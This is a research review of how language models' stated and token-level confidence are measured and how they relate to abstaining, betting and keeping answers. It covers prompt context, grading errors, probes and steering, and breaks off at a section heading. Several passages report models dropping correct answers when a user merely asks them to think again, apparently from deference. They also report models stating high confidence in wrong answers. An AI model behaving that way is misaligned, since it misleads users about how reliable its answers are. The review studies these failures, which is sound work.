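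Kim and Kang ran such a test in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered questions from four sets: trivia, school science, TruthfulQA, and four subjects from MMLU, a broad exam. This gave 20 combinations of model and question set, with 734 to 1,155 questions each. The prompt, from Tian and colleagues, asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. The model wrote its answer after "Guess:" and its stated confidence after "Probability:".

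Kim and Kang then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade the same. They computed the answer's length-normalized likelihood after each of three different texts.

| Score | Text before the answer | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Not varied | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token confidence, bare context | User's message: the question and "Answer:" | 0.568 | 0.309 |
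| Token confidence, "Answer:" slot | User's message: the question. Reply starts with "Answer:" | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Token confidence, "Guess:" slot | User's message: the full confidence prompt. Reply starts with "Guess:" | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence ranks answers better than token confidence in the bare context but worse in the "Guess:" slot, where the model originally wrote the answer. The better method changed between contexts in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in 8 of those the 95% intervals excluded zero in both contexts.

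AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a change of scale can't explain the change in AUROC. A rise from 0.568 to 0.757 means that the right answer scores higher in about 19 more of every 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. AUROC rose in all 20 combinations.

Average ECE barely changed, but only because two large changes offset each other. Average token confidence rose from 0.149 in the bare context to 0.732 in the "Guess:" slot. It was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations in the bare context and above accuracy in all 20 in the "Guess:" slot. The "Guess:" slot gave better calibration in 8 of the 10 combinations where the model was right more than half the time, and in none of the others. Two researchers could therefore disagree about which context gives better calibration just because one used harder questions.

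Kim and Kang added to the confidence prompt in steps and computed the AUROC of token confidence after each addition to find out which part of the prompt mattered.

| User's message | Reply starts with "Answer:" | Reply starts with "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Request for a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 |
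| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Most of the gain came from asking for a short guess, and asking for a probability added nothing. The short guess probably helps because chat models tend to answer a plain question in a full sentence, so the probability of starting with "Rio" depends partly on whether the model would open with words such as "The capital was...". Asking for a short guess removes much of this uncertainty about format.

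The "Guess:" slot also has a built-in advantage, because the models chose their answers there by taking the most probable token at each step. Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of answers, which the models gave when asked only for a short guess. For these answers, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.775 in the prompt that produced them, 0.730 in the "Guess:" slot and 0.573 in the bare context. The original prompt's advantage over the "Guess:" slot (0.045) is therefore much smaller than the bare context's disadvantage (0.157).

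The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, up to Qwen2.5 72B. In the base versions of the five main models, it was smaller and had no consistent direction. When the models chose among lettered options, the effect on ranking nearly disappeared. The AUROC difference between methods changed by 0.043 on average and never reversed sign. But even the plainest multiple-choice prompt asked for only a letter, which already fixed the answer format. The multiple-choice results of Kumar and colleagues and Terranova and colleagues are probably less affected by this problem than free-text results.

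Published studies don't handle the context consistently. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 studies that compared stated confidence with scores from a total of 15 methods. Nine methods took the score from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and six took it from one that did. For four of the 15, the paper didn't fully specify the context. Kim and Kang didn't report correlations between stated and token confidence, so it's unclear how much the choice of context contributed to the weak correlations in earlier studies.

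Developers face the same problem when they edit a prompt. Kim and Kang fitted a recalibration function to token confidence in one context and applied it to the same answers in the other. Functions fitted in the right context gave Brier scores of 0.170 and 0.196. Using the function from the other context worsened the score by 0.124 to 0.149, a large increase. A threshold should therefore be set with the exact prompt the system will use.

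### Changing the wording or the answer

Stated confidence also depends on the procedure, as the near-zero correlations between Ghosh and colleagues' three formats suggested. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* finds that the reliability of stated confidence depends strongly on how researchers ask for it, though some prompts produce well-calibrated numbers. Zhang and colleagues added cues about attitude to the prompt, which inflated stated confidence but didn't bring it closer to token confidence.

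In a separate test, Kim and Kang kept the confidence prompt fixed but inserted an answer of their choosing after "Guess:", so the model filled in only the probability. The models took the answer into account, since they gave answers taken from unrelated questions an average confidence of only 0.183. But their confidence in right answers averaged just 0.056 higher than in plausible wrong ones, which were other models' mistakes on the same questions. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of these pairs and gave the wrong answer higher confidence in 22%.

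The spelling of an answer affected confidence more than its correctness did. On trivia, the main form of a correct answer got 0.114 more confidence than the first accepted alternative. When Kim and Kang used that alternative as the right answer, plausible wrong answers got 0.019 more confidence than right ones. The models also gave their own wrong answers 0.044 more confidence than other models' wrong answers, and about as much as the correct answer. The models weren't told who wrote each answer, so they may simply rate an answer higher if they would have given it themselves.

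Xia and colleagues found the same weakness with a different procedure. They tested ten extraction methods on 11 models, including GPT-4o, but left out sample agreement because their measures rely on repeated samples. They measured sensitivity as how much more the scores differ between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On two of the question sets, stated confidence had a sensitivity of only 0.03 and 0.07, compared with 0.18 and 0.25 for P(True). Stated confidence seems to depend mostly on the question, so it is a poor guide to which of several candidate answers is right.

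The same study also found that most scores hardly change when the prompt's wording does. Across ten wordings of the instruction, the standard deviation of a method's scores for equivalent answers averaged between 0.01 and 0.11 on those two question sets. This does not necessarily contradict Kim and Kang, because all ten wordings told the model to give only the answer, the instruction that mattered most in their test. Saturation also makes scores look robust, as it did in Matta and colleagues' test with reworded questions.

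P(True) and similar self-checks can also be sensitive to prompt wording. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models verify their own answers with two versions of the verification prompt, and the results differed in some settings, especially on TruthfulQA.

### Scales with few values in use

Cacioli tested whether small models' stated confidence varies enough to be useful. Seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered 524 trivia questions and stated their confidence as a percentage after each answer. On average, they stated 95% or higher for 91.7% of their answers. The lowest rate for any model was 72.4%.

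Rescaling can't repair this, because any function of the stated number gives two answers with the same number the same new score. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and states 100% for 92 of its answers. At best, the eight lower numbers all belong to wrong answers. Those eight then rank below all 70 right answers, but the other 22 wrong answers tie with them:

AUROC = (70 · 8 + ½ · 70 · 22) / (70 · 30) = 0.63

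The seven models' actual AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

Cacioli classified all seven models' scores as invalid, using a screen adapted from clinical personality tests. The screen rejects a model's scores if more than 95% of them fall on the same side of 50%. This seems too strict for selective answering. A model that assigned 99% to every right answer and 60% to every wrong one would fail, even though its AUROC was 1. The seven models' low AUROCs are better evidence against their scores than the screen is.

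Cacioli also tried replacing the percentage with ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". With the percentage prompt, the seven models had answered 59–76% of the questions correctly. With the classes, five of them answered only 0.2–4.2% correctly. The models were told to rate "the answer above" before they had given one, so they may have returned a class instead of an answer. Only 31% of another model's replies were usable, and 65.2% of those were correct. Anyone comparing confidence formats should therefore first check that accuracy hasn't changed.

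Larger models also give most answers one of a few confidence numbers, but those numbers rank correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than smaller models' numbers do. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and TruthfulQA. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common numbers covered 78–92% of answers. AUROC was still between 0.74 and 0.88. GPT-5.2, which had the highest AUROC, gave its most common number, 95, for 42% of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of answers, of which 79% were correct, and its AUROC was 0.79. Concentrating on several numbers lowers AUROC less than concentrating on one, because the higher numbers can still go to the answers that are more likely to be correct. The question sets differ from Cacioli's, so model size may not explain the whole difference.

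Changing the scale helped a little. Dai and Wang tried five scales that started at 0 and ended at 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The 0–20 scale was the best on average and 0–5 the worst. For GPT-5.2, the separation between right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations, rose from 1.84 on the usual scale to 1.92 on the 0–20 scale. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models still gave numbers near 100. They seem to default to particular numbers whatever the range.

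Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried a scale from 0 to 9, and most film-review classifications got an 8 or a 9. Averaging the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, raised the number of distinct scores on each dataset from at most 12 to at least 630. The main benefit is a finer choice of thresholds. To reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews, a system would have to withhold 28.1% of answers instead of 39.7%. The ranking improved little, with AUROC over four datasets rising from 0.661 to 0.670.

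### Errors in reading and grading replies

Before researchers can evaluate a stated confidence, a program has to find it in the reply. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open models with five versions of each task's prompt. On film reviews, their program could read Mistral 7B's stated confidence in only 0.2% of replies with one version, but in at least 94% with three others. An average over the versions would hide this failure. Unreadable replies can also bias the results. In Cacioli's data, the program could not read the confidence for 18.8% of right answers, compared with 10.1% of wrong ones.

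Token confidence can be the raw probability of the chosen option letter, or it can be normalized by dividing that probability by the total for all valid letters. In the raw version, any probability on words such as "The" lowers the model's measured confidence in its answer. Across 125 combinations of model, task and prompt, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice changed ECE by 0.149 on average, and in one case from 0.891 to 0.066. Part of the effect arose because they used one rule to identify the model's answer when measuring confidence and another when measuring accuracy. With the same rule for both, the average change was 0.114.

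They also found an error in their own grading. Their program looked for the right letter at the start of the reply or of its last line, which failed when models reasoned step by step and ended with a sentence. As a result, average accuracy on a set of science questions appeared to fall from 79.6% to 14.2%. When they searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is", accuracy was 75.5%. The faulty rule would have made a well-calibrated model look very overconfident.

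Errors in grading don't always change which method looks best. Suppose they are unrelated to the confidence scores. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that are actually right. The AUROC that researchers observe is then

AUROC_observed = 0.5 + (a − b) · (AUROC_true − 0.5)

If a is 0.95 and b is 0.15, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Every method's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of methods stays the same.

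The order can change if the same thing affects both the grades and the scores. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove this and show that answer length is such a factor. Many studies grade free text with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer:

F1 = 2 · (shared words) / (words in answer + words in reference)

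For the reference "Rio de Janeiro", the wrong answer "Rio Branco" shares one word and gets a ROUGE-L score of 2/5, or 0.40. The correct answer "Before Brasília, the capital of Brazil was the city of Rio de Janeiro" shares three words but gets 6/16, or 0.375, so the common cut-off of 0.5 marks it as wrong. The product of token probabilities is also low for long answers, so it appears to detect an error when it only reflects the answer's length.

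Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence methods on four models and four question sets, changing only the grader. Answer length alone competed well with the other methods when the grader compared words or embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), but it came last when another language model judged correctness. Language-model judges agreed best with human graders on 450 answers that people had also checked. These judges may have their own biases, for instance if the same model provides both the grade and the confidence score.

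Changing only how answers are graded can greatly change how well a confidence score appears to track correctness. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) regraded answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B without changing the confidence scores. For Mistral on real Google searches, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L and 0.584 with a GPT-4o mini judge. For Llama on the same questions, the figures were 0.709 and 0.700, so the effect of the grader depends heavily on how a model writes. The grader also changed how the six methods ranked. Semantic entropy came first in only one of the six combinations of model and question set with ROUGE-L, but in all six with the judge. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that a researcher could make a chosen method look better by picking the grader that favours it.

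### What a comparison should report

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for papers that compare stated and token confidence:

| Choice | What to report |
|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer |
| Scored answer | Whether the token score and the grade both refer to the model's own answer |
| Scoring context | The full text before the answer when computing its probability |
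| Token aggregation | How the paper combines token probabilities |
| Correctness rule | The grading rule and the answer format |
| Metrics | A ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE |
| Calibration estimator | The version of ECE and its bins |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for the difference between the methods |
| Supplied answers | The source and exact wording of any answer the model rates |

The scoring context mattered most in their data. Changing it shifted the difference in ECE between the two methods by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the average size of that difference (0.304). A stricter grading rule shifted the difference by 0.181 in the bare context but by only 0.005 in the "Guess:" slot. Combining token probabilities differently shifted it by about 0.06, and using a different version of ECE shifted it by at most 0.027.

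Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend reporting the share of replies with a readable confidence for each prompt, and results from at least two wordings of the confidence question. They also recommend keeping the full replies, which allowed them to correct their own grading error.

### Findings that hold across procedures

Models remain overconfident on hard questions when the request for confidence is reworded. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested this on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, on which their five main models scored 16–29%. When the models were asked to state their confidence as a decimal, it was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. When they were asked for a percentage in a differently worded question, it was 32 to 77 points above. On easier tasks, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token confidence and sometimes worse.

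Some evidence suggests that this overconfidence has a stable source inside the model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies the internal components that contribute most to inflated confidence in Qwen2.5 3B. For each of three rewordings of the confidence question, three or four of the top five components matched those found with the original wording. This evidence comes from one small model and one set of questions.

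Stated confidence also still clusters on a few numbers on every scale that researchers have tried, and when reasoning is turned on. It depends only weakly on the answer itself, whether researchers supply the answers or the model samples them. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy kept an AUROC of at least 0.70 in all six combinations with every grader used.

The ranking of stated and token confidence on free-text questions is less stable, mostly because of the bare context. Kim and Kang found no reversal between the prompt that asked only for a short guess and the full confidence prompt that the intervals supported. Token confidence had a slightly higher average AUROC with both prompts, by 0.019 and 0.055 respectively. For small and mid-sized open models giving short answers, token confidence therefore seems to rank answers at least as well as stated confidence, as long as the prompt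 makes clear what form the answer should take.

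## Whether models act on the confidence they state

Besides requesting or computing scores, researchers can measure a model's confidence by its choices, such as whether it withholds an answer, bets on it, or keeps it when asked to think again. If stated confidence reflects whatever guides these choices, a model should withhold answers it gives low confidence. The small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested didn't do this when they could pass on a question, but larger models mostly do.

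### Predicting when a model abstains

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then asked them again with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7% right in the first round. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Token confidence from the first round predicted these abstentions about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. Stated confidence added predictive power in all four models tested, although it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token confidence did.

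*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, uses a two-phase experiment to test what stated confidence tracks. In the first phase, the model answers a question. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be right, using either ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100. The prompts in this phase don't mention abstaining. In the second phase, the model sees the question and answer again in a new call and chooses between sending the answer to a fictional user and abstaining. The standard prompt includes an instruction to be cautious and a warning that some questions have no correct option.

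For token confidence, Kumaran divided the log-probabilities of the options, ℓ, by a constant T and converted them back to probabilities:

c = softmax(ℓ / T), evaluated at the chosen option

T was chosen to give the best calibration on a separate set of questions. It ranged from 3.4 to 7.8 for models without reasoning, which means their raw probabilities were far too extreme. For GPT-4o on the factual questions, T was 4.1, which lowers a raw probability of 0.99 to 0.75 when the only other answer has 0.01.

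The main measure is the difference between two AUROCs for the same score:

gap = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness)

The first AUROC is the probability that an answer the model goes on to send has a higher score than one it withholds. These are the results for the labels and for token confidence in the four models without reasoning:

| Model and questions | Labels, correctness | Labels, abstention | Token, correctness | Token, abstention |
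|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

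The labels predict abstention better than correctness in every row. Token confidence shows a clear gap between the two in only two rows, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA. For stated confidence, the gap averaged +0.16 across all 46 conditions, which vary the model, questions, prompt and format, and was positive in 43. For token confidence, the average gap over 23 conditions was indistinguishable from zero. The direction for stated confidence is very consistent, although the 46 conditions are far from independent because they come from only eight model setups and reuse many questions. The gap also stayed positive under a neutral prompt without the warning, even though that prompt cut GPT-4o's abstentions on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%.

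Kumaran's supplement also reports how the scores correlate with one another. These are Spearman's ρ:

| Model and questions | Label and number | Label and token | Number and token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.03 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
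| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

The correlations between stated and token confidence resemble those that Kumar and colleagues found for GPT-4. The first column is more surprising, because two ways of asking a model for its confidence never correlate above 0.51, and GPT-4o's number agrees as well with its token confidence as with its label. The disagreement between formats that Ghosh and colleagues found therefore isn't confined to small models. Saturation explains part of this disagreement, most obviously for Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where 98.6% of the numbers it gave were 100.

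### Would any graded score show the gap?

The gap may not mean much. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is too low, its confidence must predict abstention better than it predicts correctness, even if it measures only the chance of being right.

Suppose confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model abstains below 0.5. Confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for correctness is 5/6, or 0.83, because answers with a 70% chance of being right are sometimes wrong. The gap of 0.17 is about the size Kumaran found.

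Kumaran accepts this and compares two accounts of stated confidence S. In both, the model abstains if S is below a threshold:

Account 1: S = T + N

Account 2: S = T + D

T is the model's evidence that the answer is right, N is noise, and D is a readiness to commit to the answer that is unrelated to whether it is right. To tell the accounts apart, Kumaran used token confidence as a stand-in for T, removed the part of stated confidence that it predicts linearly, and tested whether the remainder predicted abstention or correctness. Under the first account, the remainder should be noise, which Kumaran expects to predict neither. Under the second, it should predict abstention but not correctness.

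What remained of the stated confidence labels after removing token confidence predicted abstention in all eight conditions, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. What remained of token confidence after removing stated confidence still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the first account would produce the same pattern. The model's decision depends on S, which includes the noise N. When N pushes S below the threshold, the model abstains, so N predicts abstention too. If T and N are normally distributed with equal variance and the threshold is at the average, N alone has an AUROC of 0.83 for abstention and 0.5 for correctness. Only noise that changed between the two calls would fail to predict the decision.

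The residual test does show, more narrowly, that some factor affects both the number a model states and its decision in a separate call. Token confidence doesn't capture this factor, which is mostly unrelated to correctness. Random sampling can't explain the result, because these models ran at temperature 0. The factor could be a readiness to commit, or it could equally be a mistaken estimate of the chance of being right, which the model reports and then acts on. The second reading is compatible with Kumaran's position, since Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence.

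Kumaran emphasises conditions where the remainder's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, to 0.40 in the lowest, but saturation alone can produce such values. If nearly all stated confidences are equal, subtracting a multiple of token confidence leaves the tied answers ranked in reverse order of token confidence. Gemma 4 shows this pattern on MMLU-Pro, where token confidence had an AUROC of about 0.80 for correctness and the remainder had 0.215, close to the 0.20 that a complete reversal would give. The same artefact should lower the remainder's AUROC for abstention, so it can't explain why the labels still predicted abstention.

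Stated confidence may also resemble the decision simply because both come from calls that show the model a finished answer and ask it to judge that answer, while token confidence is measured as the model chooses the answer. Campbell and Fiske would expect two measures obtained by such similar methods to agree. P(True) is also a judgment of a finished answer, so it would have been a useful comparison, but Kumaran didn't include it.

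### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the test on Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 with reasoning turned on. The questions came from SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA (hard graduate-level questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, with free-form answers in this test). The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 conditions, with a median of 0.16. For gpt-oss on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.77 for correctness and 0.96 for abstention.

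The comparison with token confidence is much weaker here. As in Ma and colleagues' data, the answer's probability is usually close to 1 once the model has finished reasoning. On two of the question sets, Kumaran therefore cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length, asked for the current answer, and used the option probabilities at that point. On SuperGPQA this score was near chance, so Kumaran used the probabilities from the end of the reasoning instead.

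Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token confidence did in four of the seven conditions where token probabilities were available. The near-zero gap for token confidence is also weaker evidence than before, because a score that predicts nothing has a gap of zero. For example, Qwen3's token confidence on MMLU-Pro had an AUROC of 0.54 for correctness and 0.51 for abstention. Because this score barely predicts correctness, removing it from stated confidence can't remove much of the model's evidence about correctness.

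Models often made poor decisions about when to abstain. Qwen3 with reasoning got 8.8% of its questions from Humanity's Last Exam right, but it abstained on only a quarter of them. About 11% of the answers it submitted were correct.

### Activations and steering

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, in a prompt that didn't mention abstaining. One probe predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.66, and the other predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. The three confidence scores combined predicted correctness as well as the first probe, but their AUROC for predicting abstention was about 0.12 lower than the second probe's. At the end of the question, the probes reached only 0.53 and 0.68. Gemma 3 gave similar results after the answer, with 0.64 and 0.95.

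So the model's activations already contain most of what determines the decision, and its confidence scores reflect only part of it. The difference between the two probes is weaker evidence, because a model that tried to estimate correctness and often failed could show the same difference. The decision is the model's own output for nearly the same text, while correctness depends on facts the model may not know. If the model has a false belief, no probe can find the truth in its activations.

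Kumaran found that the two probes read the activations along almost perpendicular directions. This fits the view that commitment and correctness are separate, though Gemma 4's decisions hardly depended on correctness anyway. It abstained on 14% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones.

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs. The vector was the difference between average activations for answers with high and low stated confidence, minus the part it shared with the equivalent vector for token confidence. Steering toward low confidence while Gemma 4 was deciding whether to answer raised its abstention rate, and steering toward high confidence lowered the rate by a smaller amount, perhaps because it was only 15% without steering. Steering with the part of the vector specific to token confidence also changed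 the rate.

This is better evidence than a correlation because changing something linked to stated confidence changed the decision. But it comes from 200 questions in one model. The paper also shows effect sizes only in a chart and reports no comparison with a random vector. In Gemma 3, the two vectors were too similar to separate (cosine similarity of about 0.80).

The earlier experiment by Kumaran and colleagues had a much larger effect. Steering moved Gemma 3's abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%, while the accuracy of the answers it gave fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. But they built the steering vector by contrasting questions where the best option was far more probable than the abstain option with questions where it was only slightly more probable. The vector therefore included the tendency to abstain, which makes its effect on abstention less surprising.

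### Bets, searches and challenges

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of acting on confidence other than abstaining, using seven models from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured confidence with stated confidence, sample agreement, and a token score, which was the probability of "T" for true-or-false questions and P(True) for others. They found a mismatch between the models' confidence and their actions, which they call an action-belief gap.

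In the first test, models estimated the chance of events on the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt they saw a market price and bet up to $100. If q is the model's probability of Yes and p is the price, a bettor who wants the most money on average stakes everything on Yes when q is above p. One with logarithmic utility, who cares about proportional gains and losses, stakes the fraction

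f = (q − p) / (1 − p)

With q = 0.70 and p = 0.454, the model's best bet is $45 on Yes. A bet of $45 on No would be $90 away from that.

Most models could bet in line with their stated confidence on a fair coin, where the right probability is obvious. On the 366 Metaculus questions, no model bet on the side favoured by its confidence in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet against their stated confidence in most cases. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the optimum than if they had bet nothing.

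Models may have bet against their earlier estimates because the betting prompt told them to form a new estimate, which the bet then followed. Each model's choice of side correlated at around 0.9 between the two kinds of utility, so its view was fairly stable within the betting prompts. This may explain the mismatch better than the market price does. Seeing the price might reasonably change a model's estimate, but moving part of the way towards it should make the bet smaller, not switch its side. The printed prompt also contains one worked example, a bet on Yes, which could have pulled bets towards Yes.

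In the second test, models answered 400 trivia questions and could call a search tool if unsure. Pal and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and correlated each group's confidence with how often the model didn't search in that group. Perfect consistency would give +1. Most correlations were moderately positive, but Mistral's was close to zero for stated confidence, and so was Llama's for the token score.

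In the third test, researchers told each model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether the model kept it. This test didn't use stated confidence. With the token score, consistency on the same scale averaged 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these figures come from comparing group averages, which in Ni and colleagues' data gave much higher correlations than individual answers did.

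Pal and colleagues conclude that good calibration doesn't make a model act consistently with its confidence. Across their tests, the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17, with individual values from −0.46 to 0.69. Consistency correlated more strongly with task accuracy, averaging 0.51. The individual correlations compare at most seven models, which gives a standard error of about 0.4, so both averages are imprecise and compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. A weak link between calibration and consistency is still reasonable to expect, because rescaling the scores can improve calibration without changing what the model does.

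In their averages by method, sample agreement ranks first for consistency (0.61), followed by the token score (0.47) and stated confidence (0.36). However, these averages cover different tests. The one for sample agreement covers only the user-challenge test on three open models, and the one for stated confidence covers only the other two tests. The token score averaged 0.41 on the same three models in the user-challenge test, so sample agreement's lead over it does seem real.

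### Asking the model to think again

Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, treated a model's persistence in its answer as a measure of confidence. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 for short answers to 187 questions about causes and 250 about whether an argument is valid, then wrote "Please think again carefully". Each question had two options, so changing an answer always changed whether it was correct.

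When challenged, GPT-4o changed 18% of its answers about arguments, GPT-4 Turbo 88% and Mistral 98%. Mistral's accuracy fell from 68% to 33%. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 98% of its mistakes but also changed 83% of its correct answers. Of the 12% of answers it kept, 93% were correct.

Stated confidence was even less informative on these questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave every answer a score of 100, so their scores couldn't be used to predict which answers they would keep. On the questions about causes, GPT-4o kept 93% of the answers it had scored at 95 or more and 77% of the rest. GPT-4 Turbo kept 42% and 27%, and Mistral kept 16% and 0%. The correlation between scoring an answer at 95 or more and keeping it was only 0.13 to 0.21.

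Token probability was more strongly related to whether models kept their answers when asked to reconsider than to their stated confidence, but models still often changed answers that had a token probability of about 0.9. Betting odds were harder to interpret. With a short prompt, GPT-4o offered even odds on 81% of its answers, which on a two-option question implies that it was guessing, yet it kept 96% of its answers when asked to reconsider.

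The wording of the request changed the results more than any measure of confidence did. A neutral version explained that the researchers always ask models to double-check. Another used the same words after the model had stated a confidence score. The table gives the share of answers changed on the questions about causes:

| Model | Simple request | Neutral request | Neutral, after stating confidence |
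|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61% | 50% | 33% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 87% | 71% | 1% |

Mistral almost never changed an answer after stating high confidence in it. Asking for a confidence score can therefore alter the behaviour that researchers want to compare it with, which is a good reason to measure the two in separate calls, as Kumaran did. Pal and colleagues saw a related effect when they told open models to state a confidence with the first answer. The models' responses to a challenge then matched their sample agreement more closely, with consistency rising by 0.19 on average.

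Pawitan and Holmes's conclusion that these models have no coherent sense of confidence seems too strong. A request to think again implies that the answer is wrong, and a model trained to please users may change its answer however confident it is. How often a model keeps its answer then depends on its deference as well as its confidence, and the three models clearly differed in deference.

### Behaviour as a confidence score

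A decision to send or keep an answer can be judged like any other score. Since it has only two values, its AUROC for correctness is

AUROC = ½ + ½ · [P(keep | right) − P(keep | wrong)]

In Kumaran's data, this gives 0.51 to 0.61 for models without reasoning and 0.52 to 0.63 for reasoning models. For persistence in Pawitan and Holmes's two main question sets, the range is 0.51 to 0.68. Token confidence in Kumaran's models without reasoning gives 0.62 to 0.80. Ties somewhat lower the results for two-valued scores, but these decisions are still poor guides to which answers are right.

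Models' behaviour is also no steadier than the confidence they state. Llama 3.1 70B abstained so rarely that Kumaran and colleagues left it out of their analysis. When they told models to abstain below a given level of confidence, a prompt that worked for GPT-4o barely affected Gemma 3, and they had to search through 20 paraphrases to find one that worked for it. No single measure of confidence, including behaviour, can be treated as the true one and used to check the others.

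The choice of confidence score also depends on whether a developer wants to predict a model's behaviour or catch its wrong answers. On Kumaran's evidence, stated confidence predicts a model's decisions well, so it suits a developer who wants to know when an agent will defer to a human. Catching wrong answers requires a score that predicts correctness. Stated confidence is a weak check on a model that already decides for itself when to abstain, because the stated confidence and the decisions to abstain tend to be wrong in the same cases.

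Kumaran's figures suggest that selecting answers by token confidence would give higher accuracy than letting the model decide which to send. GPT-4o sent 28% of its SimpleQA answers, and 80% of those were right. If its token confidence follows normal distributions with equal spread for right and wrong answers, sending the 28% with the highest token confidence would have given about 86%. Gemma 4 sent 85% of its answers and was right on 59% of them, barely above its 58% overall. Under the same assumption, sending the 85% with the highest token confidence would have given about 62%.

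## What activations show about the sources of disagreement

When a model gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence, its activations may contain no sign of the error, or they may contain one that doesn't affect the confidence it states. These two cases look the same from the output alone, so several groups have examined the activations of models with downloadable weights.

### Directions, steering and patching

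A linear probe takes as input a list of activations, h, which researchers treat as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. The probe's weights, w, are a direction in this space, and w · h measures how far the point lies along it. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about correctness, but the model may never use that information. Researchers can test whether it does by steering, which moves the activations along a direction, as in the abstention study, or by patching, which replaces the activations at one position with those from another run. If the stated confidence then changes, the altered activations influence it.

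### When the model computes its stated confidence

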